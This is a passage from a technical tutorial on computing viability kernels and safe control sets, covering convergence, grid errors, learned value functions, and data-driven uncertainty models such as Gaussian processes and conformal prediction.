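The viable pairs are still the largest control constraint, but a designer may want a smaller one, perhaps to save fuel. In the gusty example, the viable pairs are push and strong push at height 1 and strong push at height 2. The designer can remove push at height 1, but removing strong push at height 2 would leave the ship with no permitted action at a height that both remaining pairs can lead to. Of the seven non-empty subsets of these three pairs, only three are control constraints, and all three contain strong push at height 2. Massiani and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition: a designer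 can remove any pairs from a control constraint as long as its projection stays the same.

The union of two control constraints $A$ and $B$ is also a control constraint. If a pair belongs to $A$, its next states lie in the projection of $A$, and so in the projection of $A \cup B$. The same holds for pairs in $B$. Two teams can therefore combine their results by taking the union, even if they used different models, provided the real next state always lies in both models' predictions.

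Allowing only the pairs that two control constraints share is not always safe. In calm air, one constraint might allow hold at height 1 and strong push at height 2, so that the ship alternates between the two heights. Another might allow hold at height 1 and push at height 2, so that the ship drops to height 2 and stays there. Each constraint is safe alone, but their only common pair is hold at height 1, which takes the ship to a height where no action is allowed. An engineer who enforces both a collision rule and a speed rule can create the same kind of dead end. Running the remove-and-project procedure again on the common pairs fixes this by returning the largest control constraint they contain, which here is empty.

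### When there are infinitely many states

For continuous systems the procedure may never finish. The earlier scalar system, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|x| \le 10$, $|u| \le 1$ and $|w| \le 0.2$, has the kernel $[-4, 4]$. The procedure starts from a half-width of 10. If the current half-width is $c$, the next one is the largest from which the controller can always get back inside $c$, which is $(c + 0.8)/1.2$. This gives 9, then 8.17, then 7.47, and after $k$ rounds

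$$c_k = 4 + \frac{6}{1.2^k}.$$

After 20 rounds, the half-width is still 4.16. The interval from each round contains states from which disturbances can force a failure, so software that stops early returns an unsafe interval.

Finite termination needs extra assumptions even when the controller has no choice to make. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) calls the known sufficient conditions relatively mild and gives one based on a stable equilibrium. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) shows that for some linear systems the same iteration can instead start at the origin and grow towards the largest set, and that every intermediate set is safe to use. The analyst can therefore stop whenever the set is large enough. In the scalar system, the controller can keep the state within $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Starting from that set, the formula above gives half-widths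 of 0.83, 1.36 and so on, reaching 3.90 after 20 rounds.

Even infinitely many rounds may not be enough to find the kernel. Suppose that in some state $s$ the controller can choose any whole number $n$, and that choosing $n$ leads to failure after exactly $n$ steps. After $k$ rounds, $s$ is still in the set because the controller could choose a number larger than $k$. No finite round removes $s$, but every choice eventually leads to failure, so $s$ does not belong to the kernel.

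Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, studied when feedback can keep an uncertain system in a region for all time and how the $n$-step region changes as $n$ grows. The paper shows that the $n$-step region converges to a steady state under a compactness assumption, though it may not in general.

The counterexample works because the controller relies on a different action in each round. This cannot happen under the cautious test with finitely many actions, because some action must pass in infinitely many rounds. Since the sets only shrink, that action passes in every round. The argument is simpler when there are no actions to choose between, and *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) uses it to show that the intersection of the sets from all rounds is the largest robust invariant set.

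If the actions are continuous, the cautious test gives the right limit under the following conditions:

- The set of actions is *compact*, which for numerical actions means closed and bounded.
- The safe set $S_0$ is closed, so it includes its own boundary.
- $F$ is *lower semicontinuous*: if $y$ is a possible outcome of a pair, then nearby pairs have possible outcomes near $y$.

To see why, suppose a sequence of pairs that pass the test for a closed set $S_k$ converges to a pair $(s,a)$. By lower semicontinuity, any outcome $y$ in $F(s,a)$ is the limit of outcomes of those pairs. These outcomes lie in $S_k$, which is closed, so $y$ does too, and the limiting pair also passes. The set $Q_{k+1}$ is therefore closed. Because the action space is compact, the projection $S_{k+1}$ is also closed, and the argument can repeat. For a state that survives every round, the actions that pass in round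 $k$ form a non-empty closed set, each contained in the one before. By compactness, these sets have a common member, and that action keeps every outcome inside all the $S_k$.

The counterexample shows what each condition does. Relabel action $n$ as the number $1/n$, and place the state that has $m$ steps left before failure at position $1/m$ on a line. The actions approach 0 but do not include it, so the action set is not compact. If we add action 0, continuity forces it to lead to position 0, and position 0 to lead to itself. The state $s$ then has a safe action. But if position 0 is a failure state, the safe set is not closed, and $s$ again survives every round without belonging to the kernel.

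The optimistic test instead requires *upper semicontinuity*, meaning that if a sequence of pairs converges to $(s,a)$, any limit point of their outcomes must be an outcome of $(s,a)$. Each $F(s,a)$ must also be compact, because otherwise a pair could have infinitely many outcomes, each allowing the system to stay safe longer than the last but none allowing it to stay safe forever.

In models of the form $f(s,a,w)$, the transition map is lower semicontinuous if $f$ is continuous in $s$ and $a$, whatever the set $W$. Upper semicontinuity requires further assumptions, and *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) derives it from a compact disturbance set and a continuity condition on $f$. Models with sudden switches, such as a foot striking the ground, often include the outcomes from both sides at the switching point.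 These models are upper but not lower semicontinuous, so they don't meet the conditions for the cautious test, but an analyst can still use a finite set of actions. For systems that switch between modes, *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) proves that if the procedure starts from a compact set, its limit is compact and another round leaves that limit unchanged.

### A margin instead of a yes or no

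The procedure sorts states into safe and unsafe. A *value function*, like the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, also shows how close to failure the system will come. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside. The value then satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a}\, \min_{s' \in F(s,a)} V(s')\Big\}.$$

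As before, $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system reaches under the best control, but now assuming the worst outcome at every step. The analyst starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. With finitely many states, the states whose value is still positive after $k$ rounds are exactly those in $S_k$, so this procedure computes the same sets and also gives each state's margin.

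For the gusty spaceship, let the margin be the number of heights above the crash, which is 4, 3, 2 and 1 for heights 1 to 4. The values are 3, 3, 1 and 0 after the first round and 3, 3, 0 and 0 after the second, and then they stop changing. The kernel is {1, 2}, the set of heights with positive values. Height 1 has a margin of 4 but a value of 3, because a gust can always push the ship down to height 2.

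The iteration's starting point matters because the equation has more than one solution. Setting $V = 0$ everywhere also satisfies it, but would mean that no state is safe. For pure avoidance, such false solutions never exceed the true one, so they are cautious. In *reach-avoid* problems, where the system must also arrive at a target, false solutions can be too optimistic. If the system can rest in a safe place outside the target, the corresponding equation allows that state to have a positive value, as though resting there would eventually lead to the target.

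*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes the false solutions by multiplying future values by a discount factor below 1. The equation then has exactly one solution, whose sign separates the states that can reach the target from the rest. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) explains that discounting fails for pure avoidance. The discounted margin shrinks to zero over an endless safe run, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero instead of a positive one. The paper therefore uses no discount when there is no target to reach.

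### Grids that call unsafe states safe

The most direct way to handle a continuous system is to divide the states and actions into a grid, but the number of state-action pairs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Heim and Spröwitz needed 640,000 pairs for one state variable and one action. At the same resolution, the race car from earlier, with five state variables and two actions, would need about $2 \times 10^{20}$ pairs. Even 20 values per variable would make 1.3 billion. According to Heim and Spröwitz, more specialised algorithms can generally reach six to ten dimensions, but they work only for particular classes of system.

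Rounding to a grid can also make unsafe states appear safe. The scalar system without disturbance has a kernel of half-width 5. Suppose an analyst uses grid points 0.5 apart and rounds each next state to the nearest one. From $x = 5.5$ with full correction, the next state is 5.6, which rounds back to 5.5. On the grid, the system stays at 5.5 forever, although the real system eventually fails. The point 6 also appears safe, since its next state, 6.2, rounds to 6. The computed kernel therefore has half-width 6, and its states with $|x| > 5$ are unsafe.

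Tabbara and colleagues point out that the kernel a viability algorithm computes at any finite resolution may be neither an outer nor an inner approximation of the true kernel, and may label unsafe states as safe. The usual guarantees hold only as the grid spacing approaches zero.

To fix this, Tabbara and colleagues make the grid cells the states and use a set-valued transition map, so a cell's next states are all the cells the system could enter from anywhere inside it. To find them, they follow the cell's centre for one step and draw a box around the result. The size of the box comes from a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. The cautious test on cells then gives a lower bound on the value function, and the optimistic test gives an upper bound.

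For the scalar system with cells 0.5 wide, the cautious test proves the interval $[-4.5, 4.5]$ safe. It drops the cell from 4.5 to 5 because the next state can be exactly 5, which touches a cell that was already removed. The optimistic test proves that states beyond 8 always lead to failure. The cells in between are undecided at this resolution. With cells 0.05 wide, the undecided region shrinks to between 4.95 and 5.3. Tabbara and colleagues save memory by splitting only the undecided cells.

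One good action is enough to prove that a cell is safe, so the analyst can test a few representative ones. Proving that a cell is doomed requires ruling out every action, so that half of their result assumes either a finite set of actions or an enlarged box that covers the untested ones. In the discounted reach-avoid problem, both bounds hold after every round, so the computation can stop early. In the avoid problem, the lower bound starts too high and falls, as the half-widths did in the scalar example, so the computation has to run until the bound settles.

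They tested the method on a car that drives at constant speed around a round obstacle and controls only its rate of turn. On a grid of 120 × 120 × 120 cells, the avoid computation converged after 89 iterations. It proved that 973,616 cells were safe and that failure was unavoidable from another 464,032, leaving about 17% undecided. They then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and no run violated its guaranteed margin. On the reach-avoid version, their code took 2.69 seconds. ROCS 2.0, an established tool with comparable guarantees, took between 18 and 1,443 seconds depending on its settings, and certified less.

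The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the reported examples with two to four state variables, refinement settled 88% to 98% of the state space. For a bicycle model with five, it had settled only 11.5% when the next refinement exceeded the computer's 18 GB of memory.

These guarantees also concern the computed transition map, and the experiments did not bound its numerical integration error. The car moves 0.3 units between checks, so it could in principle cut into the edge of the obstacle by up to about 0.02 units undetected. The method also assumes known dynamics, so an analyst with a learned model would have to enlarge every box by the model's error as well.

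Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, raise another objection to ordinary grids, which is that computers round numbers. They use interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through every calculation. Their method first finds small regions around equilibrium points and proves that the system can stay in them. It then adds boxes from which some control leads into the proven region, discards boxes from which every control leads out, and splits the rest. For a car on a hilly road, with position and speed as its only state variables, finding the starting regions took 10 seconds and growing them took 1 hour 23 minutes.

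### Eliminating the action from inequalities

For linear systems, an analyst can often avoid the grid by describing sets with linear inequalities. A bounded set of this kind is a *polytope*. To apply the cautious test, the analyst only has to tighten each inequality by the most that the disturbance can reduce its margin.

In the scalar system with $|w| \le 0.2$, the next state must satisfy $|x'| \le 10$ for every $w$, so the part the controller determines must satisfy $|1.2x + u| \le 9.8$. Together with $|u| \le 1$, this describes the pairs that survive the first round. Written as limits on $u$, the inequalities are

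$$-9.8 - 1.2x \le u \le 9.8 - 1.2x, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

A suitable $u$ exists exactly when every lower limit is at most every upper limit. Comparing $-1$ with $9.8 - 1.2x$ gives $x \le 9$, and comparing $-9.8 - 1.2x$ with $1$ gives $x \ge -9$. The other comparisons always hold. These conditions no longer involve $u$, so they define the projection, $[-9, 9]$, which is the same as the first round gave. This technique is called *Fourier–Motzkin elimination*. Planners apply the same kind of projection to whole sequences of actions.

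The number of comparisons can grow quickly. If 20 inequalities limit an action from below and 20 from above, eliminating it produces 400 new ones. If those split evenly, eliminating a second action produces 40,000. Most are redundant, and software has to find and delete them after each step. The space around an obstacle is also not a single polytope, so the analyst has to keep track of a collection of polytopes, which can grow in number from round to round.

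The sets eventually need simplifying, but $F(s,a)$ may only grow and $S_k$ may only shrink. We can therefore replace $S_k$ with the convex hull of some of its vertices, but we can't delete a non-redundant inequality, because that would enlarge the polytope.

Errors from shrinking accumulate. If each round in the scalar system trims the half-width by an extra $\varepsilon$, the half-width converges to $4 - 6\varepsilon$ instead of 4. Trimming an extra 0.1 per round therefore gives a final half-width of 3.4. An outward error of the same size would give 4.6, and everything beyond 4 would be unsafe.

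A controller may also be unable to keep the system in a smaller set. The interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$ lies deep inside the scalar kernel, but no controller can hold the system there, because the disturbance alone spreads the next state over a range of 0.4. The final set must therefore pass one exact round of the test, in which every state in the set must have an action whose possible next states all lie in the set. The interval $[-3.9, 3.9]$ passes. A set that passes is safe however the analyst found it, even by guessing.

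### Certifying a learned value function

For systems too large for a grid, this suggests training a neural network to produce a candidate value function and then checking it with a separate calculation. The check is necessary because training only makes the network satisfy the value equation approximately. The average error can be small even when the errors in a few states are large, and a single unsafe state with a positive value invalidates a safety claim.

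*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-Patch, an algorithm that repairs a learned value function by recomputing values only in grid cells near the edge of the network's proposed safe set. When a cell's value falls, the algorithm adds the neighbouring cells to the list of cells to recompute, and it stops when the list is empty. In their simulations, this was 10 to 100 times faster than recomputing the whole grid. If the algorithm converges, it finds the largest set within the proposed one in which the system can stay. It can therefore remove states misclassified as safe, but it cannot recover a safe region that the network missed. Tonkens and colleagues also state that their guarantees hold only for the discretised state space, so the rounding problem of ordinary grids remains.

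Li and colleagues avoid the grid. They train networks for the value function, the controller and a worst-case opponent, and then certify small balls of starting states for reach-avoid problems. From the centre of a ball, they simulate the learned controller without disturbance and record its actions. If the ball has radius $\varepsilon_x$ and disturbances have size at most $\varepsilon_d$, the true state after $t$ steps of the same actions lies within

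$$L^t \varepsilon_x + L_d\, \varepsilon_d\, (1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1})$$

of the simulated one, where $L$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the disturbance. If every state within that distance is safe at each step up to some time, and all of them are in the target at that time, the whole ball is certified. The work grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The bound itself can grow quickly, though: with $L = 1.1$, the initial uncertainty is four times as large after 15 steps and 17 times as large after 30. Because the actions are fixed in advance, feedback does nothing to reduce it. A second version of the check, which solves a series of optimisation problems, can give tighter bounds but takes longer.

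Their main test was a race between two small drones, with 12 state variables in total, in which one drone must overtake the other without flying through its downwash. From random states that the network classified as safe, the learned controller succeeded 89% of the time. From states that passed the tighter check, it succeeded every time. In a simulated motorway overtaking task, the figures were 99% and 100%. The disturbances in these trials were random, so the perfect scores are consistent with the worst-case guarantee but could not prove it.

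Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. After they excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking failures, the drone overtook successfully from all 50. The model did not include either cause as a disturbance. The certificate covers the drone only until it reaches its target, so claiming safety after that point would require a target inside the robust kernel.

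## Building the set from data

The proofs so far all require a set-valued map $F$ that contains the true next state. When the dynamics are unknown, the analyst has to build that map from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state.

Safety requires containment at every state-action pair the controller may use, at every step. A wrong prediction does no harm at a pair that the cautious test rejects, but the test tends to accept the pairs where $F$ is wrong, so being right at most pairs is not enough. Suppose that none of ten actions is safe in some state, and that each predicted set has an independent 5% chance of wrongly lying inside the kernel. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one action passes the test and the controller uses an unsafe action.

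Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, call containment with high probability the "fundamental assumption" of model-based safe learning, and say that most neural-network models struggle to meet it. "High probability" can mean that a bound holds at all pairs at once unless the data were unlucky, or that it holds only for most pairs drawn from some distribution. The kernel proofs need the first kind of bound.

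### Limiting how fast the dynamics can change

The simplest construction assumes that similar pairs have similar outcomes. Let $s' = f(s,a) + w$, where $f$ is unknown and the disturbance $w$ has size at most $b$. Suppose we know Lipschitz constants $L_X$ and $L_U$, which limit how fast $f$ can change with the state and with the action. A recorded transition $(s_i, a_i, s_i')$ then restricts the outcome of every other pair, and $F$ contains the outcomes that satisfy all the restrictions:

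$$F(s,a) = \{\,y : \|y - s_i'\| \le L_X\|s - s_i\| + L_U\|a - a_i\| + 2b \ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

The bound $b$ appears twice because one disturbance affected the recording and another will affect the new step.

Suppose the analyst does not know the formula $1.2x + u$ in the earlier scalar system, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.2$, but has two recordings, both with $u = -1$. The system moved from $x = 2$ to 1.5 in one and from $x = 4$ to 3.7 in the other. With $L_X = 1.5$, the next state from $x = 3$ under the same action must lie within $1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9$ of both 1.5 and 3.7, which leaves the interval from 1.8 to 3.4. This interval contains all the true possibilities, which run from 2.4 to 2.8, but is four times as wide as necessary.

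If the constants and $b$ are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty for every pair and every step. But $L_X$ is hard to know. Suppose the analyst had used $L_X = 1.0$, which is below the true value of 1.2. The two recordings are consistent with this value because disturbances could explain the difference. Yet at $x = 5$, the set would run from 2.3 to 4.9, while the true next state can be anywhere from 4.8 to 5.2. Data can show that a Lipschitz constant is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function may be steeper somewhere between the recordings.

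A much smaller constant produces a visible contradiction. With $L_X = 0.6$, no outcome at $x = 3$ is compatible with both recordings, so $F(3)$ is empty, and software has to treat this as an error.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) applies the same idea to whole grid cells. It draws a ball around each recorded next state, with a radius large enough to account for the farthest state in the cell, so one recording covers every starting point in that cell. The method assumes that both Lipschitz constants are known.

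Other methods estimate the Lipschitz constant from the data. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates its estimate at each step, but acknowledges that the computed sets may fail to contain the true ones while data are sparse. Without noise, the steepest slope between two recorded points cannot exceed the true constant, so an estimate based on that slope can be too low and make the computed sets too small.

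Lipschitz bounds also need a lot of data. In the scalar system, with $L_X = 1.5$ and $L_U = 1$, it takes about 1,500 evenly spaced recordings to keep the sum of the two distance terms to at most 0.2 everywhere. This number grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables, as it does for a grid.

### Gaussian-process bands

*Gaussian-process regression* fits a function to data and gives, at every pair $(s,a)$, a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$ that grows with distance from the data. How fast it grows depends on the *kernel*, a function that specifies how similar two pairs are (unrelated to viability kernels). For a fixed kernel, $\sigma$ depends only on where the samples lie, not on the outcomes observed there, so it can be small even where the predictions are poor.

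A guarantee comes from multiplying $\sigma$ by a suitable factor $\beta$. In a standard form, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a) \quad \text{for all } (s,a),$$

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det(I + K/\lambda) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of similarities between the samples, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the fit, and $R$ limits how often large noise values occur. $B$ is an upper bound on the complexity of $f$, measured by its norm in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the space of functions associated with the kernel. A function that is large or varies sharply has a large norm.

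The probability is over the data. Unless the noise in the samples was unusually misleading, the band is correct at every pair, so the risk does not grow as the controller takes more steps. The band covers $f$ without the disturbance, so the analyst widens it by the disturbance bound $b$ to obtain $F$. If the state has several variables, each needs its own band, and their values of $\delta$ add up.

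Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 100 adds only 9.2 under the square root, so higher confidence widens the bound only a little. $B$, however, enters the formula directly, and someone has to supply it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) fits one Gaussian process to each state variable and assumes a known $B$ for each. It explains that the worst-case model error cannot be estimated in general without some such assumption. A function could have a narrow spike between two samples without affecting the data, and $B$ rules out spikes that are too sharp.

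According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive $B$ from the knowledge they usually have, and experiments with an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that the rules of thumb people use in practice invalidate the safety guarantees.

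For some systems no valid $B$ exists. The function space of the squared-exponential kernel contains no polynomial except zero, so it does not contain $1.2x + u$, and no finite $B$ is valid for our scalar system. The analyst could add a linear term to the model and use the Gaussian process only for the remainder, but would have to know that the linear term was needed.

Some methods try to obtain $B$ from the data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples accumulate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimator with statistical guarantees and uses it to tune controllers safely on a real inverted pendulum. These methods still need assumptions, because the function could spike between samples. The survey *Gaussian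 processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes the problem as largely unsolved.

The survey also discusses a Bayesian alternative, which treats $f$ as a random draw from the Gaussian process and so does not need $B$. The probability $1-\delta$ is then an average over all the functions that could be drawn, and may not hold for the engineer's particular machine. The survey therefore recommends non-Bayesian bounds when the application needs robust safety guarantees.

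A valid band can also be too wide to be useful. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests three bounds on a control problem with one state variable, where the next state must stay above a limit. The controller replaces the unknown part of the dynamics with the lower edge of the band, so a wider band permits fewer actions. Over 1,000 learning steps, with $\delta = 0.001$, the choice of bound alone changed how often the controller succeeded.

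Computation time is another obstacle, since for an exact fit it grows with the cube of the number of samples. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces this time by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of sinusoidal functions, and adds two terms to the bound to cover the approximation error. The analyst still has to supply $B$ to compute the bound.

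### Linear models that fit the data

If the dynamics are known to be linear, $s' = As + Ga + w$ with $w$ in a known set $W$, only the matrices $A$ and $G$ are unknown. Instead of choosing the best-fitting pair of matrices, the analyst keeps every pair that could have produced the recordings:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(A,G) : s_i' - As_i - Ga_i \in W \ \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The true matrices belong to $\mathcal{M}$ because the true disturbances lay in $W$. $F(s,a)$ is the set of values $As + Ga + w$ for all models $(A,G)$ in $\mathcal{M}$ and all $w$ in $W$. As with Lipschitz bounds, the guarantee is deterministic and holds for every state-action pair at every step.

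We can apply this to the two earlier recordings, assuming that the effect of $u$ is known and only the factor multiplying $x$ is unknown. The recording at $x = 2$ restricts the factor to between 1.15 and 1.35, and the one at $x = 4$ restricts it to between 1.125 and 1.225. To fit both recordings, the factor must be between 1.15 and 1.225. The table compares the resulting predictions for $u = -1$ with the Lipschitz predictions.

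| Assumption | Next states from $x = 3$ | Next states from $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| True system | 2.4 to 2.8 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| Linear, effect of $u$ known | 2.25 to 2.88 | 4.55 to 5.33 |
| Lipschitz, $L_X = 1.5$ | 1.8 to 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.6 |
| Lipschitz, $L_X = 1.0$ (wrong) | 2.3 to 2.9 | 2.3 to 4.9 |

The linear model gives much tighter sets, and it can extrapolate. Its robust kernel follows from the largest possible factor:

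$$1.225c - 1 + 0.2 \le c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \le 3.56.$$

Two recordings are therefore enough to certify 89% of the true kernel, which has half-width 4. The proof depends on the assumption of linearity at every state, including those far from any data.

The data must also be varied enough to separate the effect of the state from that of the action. If the controller always chose $u = -0.5x$ during recording, the data would show only their combined effect, and $\mathcal{M}$ would be unbounded. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring the matrix of recorded states and actions to have full row rank. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a similar rank condition for nonlinear systems with unknown parameters. This condition bounds the set of possible parameters, so the method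 can test a candidate safe set using only the corners of the parameter set. If the data has not yet been collected, the engineer can choose inputs that make it more informative, which is the subject of *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026).

New recordings can shrink $\mathcal{M}$ but not enlarge it. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) uses this to tighten reachable sets while the system runs. But if $W$ is too small, new recordings can also exclude the true model. In our example, with a disturbance bound of 0.05, one recording would require the factor to be at least 1.225 and the other would require it to be at most 1.1875. No model satisfies both, which shows that the bound is too small. A less severe underestimate can exclude the true model and still leave others that fit, so the error may go undetected.

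If each recorded state is the true state plus a sensor error $v$, the mismatch in a recording includes $v' - Av$, where $v'$ is the error in the next state and $A$ is unknown. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) handles this by enlarging the set of permitted errors, using an upper bound on how much $A$ can amplify a sensor error. For sensor errors of up to 0.05 and an amplification factor of at most 1.3, the allowance is $0.05 \times (1 + 1.3) = 0.115$. The analyst therefore needs to know this bound before using the data to find the model.

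### The kernel stops where the data stop

Without a strong assumption such as linearity, error bounds grow with distance from the data. Suppose an analyst has plenty of recordings of the scalar system with $|x| \le 3$ and none with $|x| > 3$. The model's prediction happens to be exactly $1.2x + u$, but the analyst can only guarantee that the error, including the disturbance, is at most 0.2 for $|x| \le 3$ and at most 1.0 elsewhere.

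From $x = 3$, full correction leads to at most $3.6 - 1 + 0.2 = 2.8$, so the system can stay within $[-3, 3]$. From any $x$ above 3, full correction could lead to $1.2x - 1 + 1 = 1.2x$, so the state might grow by 20% at each step until the system fails. The robust kernel is therefore $[-3, 3]$, although the true system can stay safe from anywhere in $[-4, 4]$.

Improving the model extends the kernel beyond 3 only once the outer error bound falls below 0.4, because for $x$ just above 3 the correction exceeds the natural growth by only 0.4. Reducing the bound from 1.0 to 0.5 therefore leaves the kernel at 3, while reducing it to 0.3 extends the kernel to 3.5.

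How can the controller get such data without leaving the kernel? If the bound jumps at the edge of the data, it can't. If the bound rises gradually, some states just beyond the data are already provably safe, and the controller can visit them and record what happens. Suppose the bound is 0.2 within the data and rises by 1.5 for each unit of distance beyond them. With data up to $d$, the kernel then extends to

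$$c = \frac{0.8 + 1.5d}{1.7}.$$

Starting from $d = 3$, the kernel reaches 3.12 after the first round. If each round collects data up to the new edge, the kernel reaches 3.71 after ten rounds and 3.92 after twenty, and approaches 4 without passing it.

A neural network's predicted uncertainty is not necessarily large where training data is missing, so Gallieri and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps it large in unfamiliar regions. In their simulations of an inverted pendulum, the computed safe region grew as they added data. Some planners instead use the disagreement within a neural-network ensemble, but disagreement alone does not guarantee containment.

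### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no Lipschitz constant, complexity bound or model class. The analyst fits any model $\hat f$ and then measures its errors on $n$ further transitions, the *calibration* data, which played no part in the fit. For a chosen miss rate $\alpha$, let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad F(s,a) = \{\,y : \|y - \hat f(s,a)\| \le q\,\}.$$

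With 1,000 calibration transitions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 901st smallest error. The probability that $F$ contains the next state of a new transition, called its *coverage*, is then at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee also holds for a poor model, but with a larger $q$.

The proof assumes that the $n+1$ transitions are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. Independent transitions from a single distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run usually aren't, because each state depends on the one before.

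Coverage is also an average. Suppose 95% of the calibration pairs lie in the middle of the kernel, where the model is accurate, and 5% lie near its edge, where the model is always wrong. $F$ can then have 95% coverage and still miss every time the system comes near the edge, where a miss matters most. The proof that a larger $F$ gives a smaller kernel does not apply, because $F$ does not contain the true map.

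The average is also over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage varies from one set to another. With 1,000 independent calibration points and a 90% target, the coverage for a given set is usually between 88% and 92%.

### Small risks over many steps

Even with 95% coverage at every step, the chance of no misses in a 100-step run would be only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, if misses were independent. They may not be independent, so per-step coverage alone does not determine how many runs contain a miss. As many as 95% of runs could have none if the misses were all in the same few runs, or every run could have one if they were spread out.

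A *union bound* holds even if the misses are related, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total risk over 100 steps at or below 0.05, we can limit the risk at each step to 0.0005. Conformal prediction can provide this only if $k \le n$, which requires at least 1,999 calibration points. With exactly 1,999, $q$ is the largest error among them, so a single outlier determines the size of every predicted set.

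The analyst can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the largest error in each run as that run's score. Nineteen independent runs of 100 steps are then enough to cover a complete new run with 95% probability. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. But the guarantee ends at step 100, whereas a robust kernel is meant to keep the system safe indefinitely.

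Like a disturbance that exceeds its bound, a miss does not always cause a failure, so the union bound can greatly overstate the risk.

### A new controller invalidates the calibration

Changing the controller changes the states the system visits, so calibration data collected under the old controller no longer represent the system's behavior under the new one. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the usual case as a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of states changes but the distribution of errors in any given state does not.

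Suppose the old controller spent 90% of its time in a region where predictions miss 2% of the time, and 10% in a region where they miss 32% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%. If a new controller spends half its time in each region, the miss rate rises to 17%, although neither the model nor the machine has changed.

In safety analysis, the analyst uses $F$ to decide which actions the controller may take. Those actions affect where the system goes, so the calibration may no longer apply. One remedy is to weight each calibration point by how much more or less likely it would be under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially when the data have many dimensions.

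*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the predicted sets instead. If $q$ is the valid radius under the current controller, the next controller uses $q + M$, where $M$ bounds how far the update can shift the outcomes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly bounds the worst-case shift for controllers built on barrier functions. Both methods favour small updates, because a large update needs a large allowance. They also need a reliable bound on how strongly outcomes respond to the controller, so they still depend on an assumption about sensitivity.

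### ReCORS: conformal sets for whole runs

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, which combines conformal prediction with a forward safety check. ReCORS trains a neural-network model of the dynamics together with a controller. The model predicts the next $K$ states from a given initial state, and a conformal radius around each prediction turns the predicted trajectory into a tube. If the tube does not touch the failure set, the initial state counts as verified.

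The ReCORS experiments used 1,000 calibration runs and 2,000 verification runs in each of seven settings, including drones, lane following and cart-pole, where a cart balances a pole. On cart-pole, ReCORS gave high verified safety to 50 steps (2.5 seconds) and beyond, while none of the five competing methods gave useful guarantees beyond 20 steps (one second). Two competing methods also gave long guarantees on some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

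The theorem behind these figures gives a lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe for $K$ steps. If $|V|$ of $N$ verification starts pass the check, the bound is

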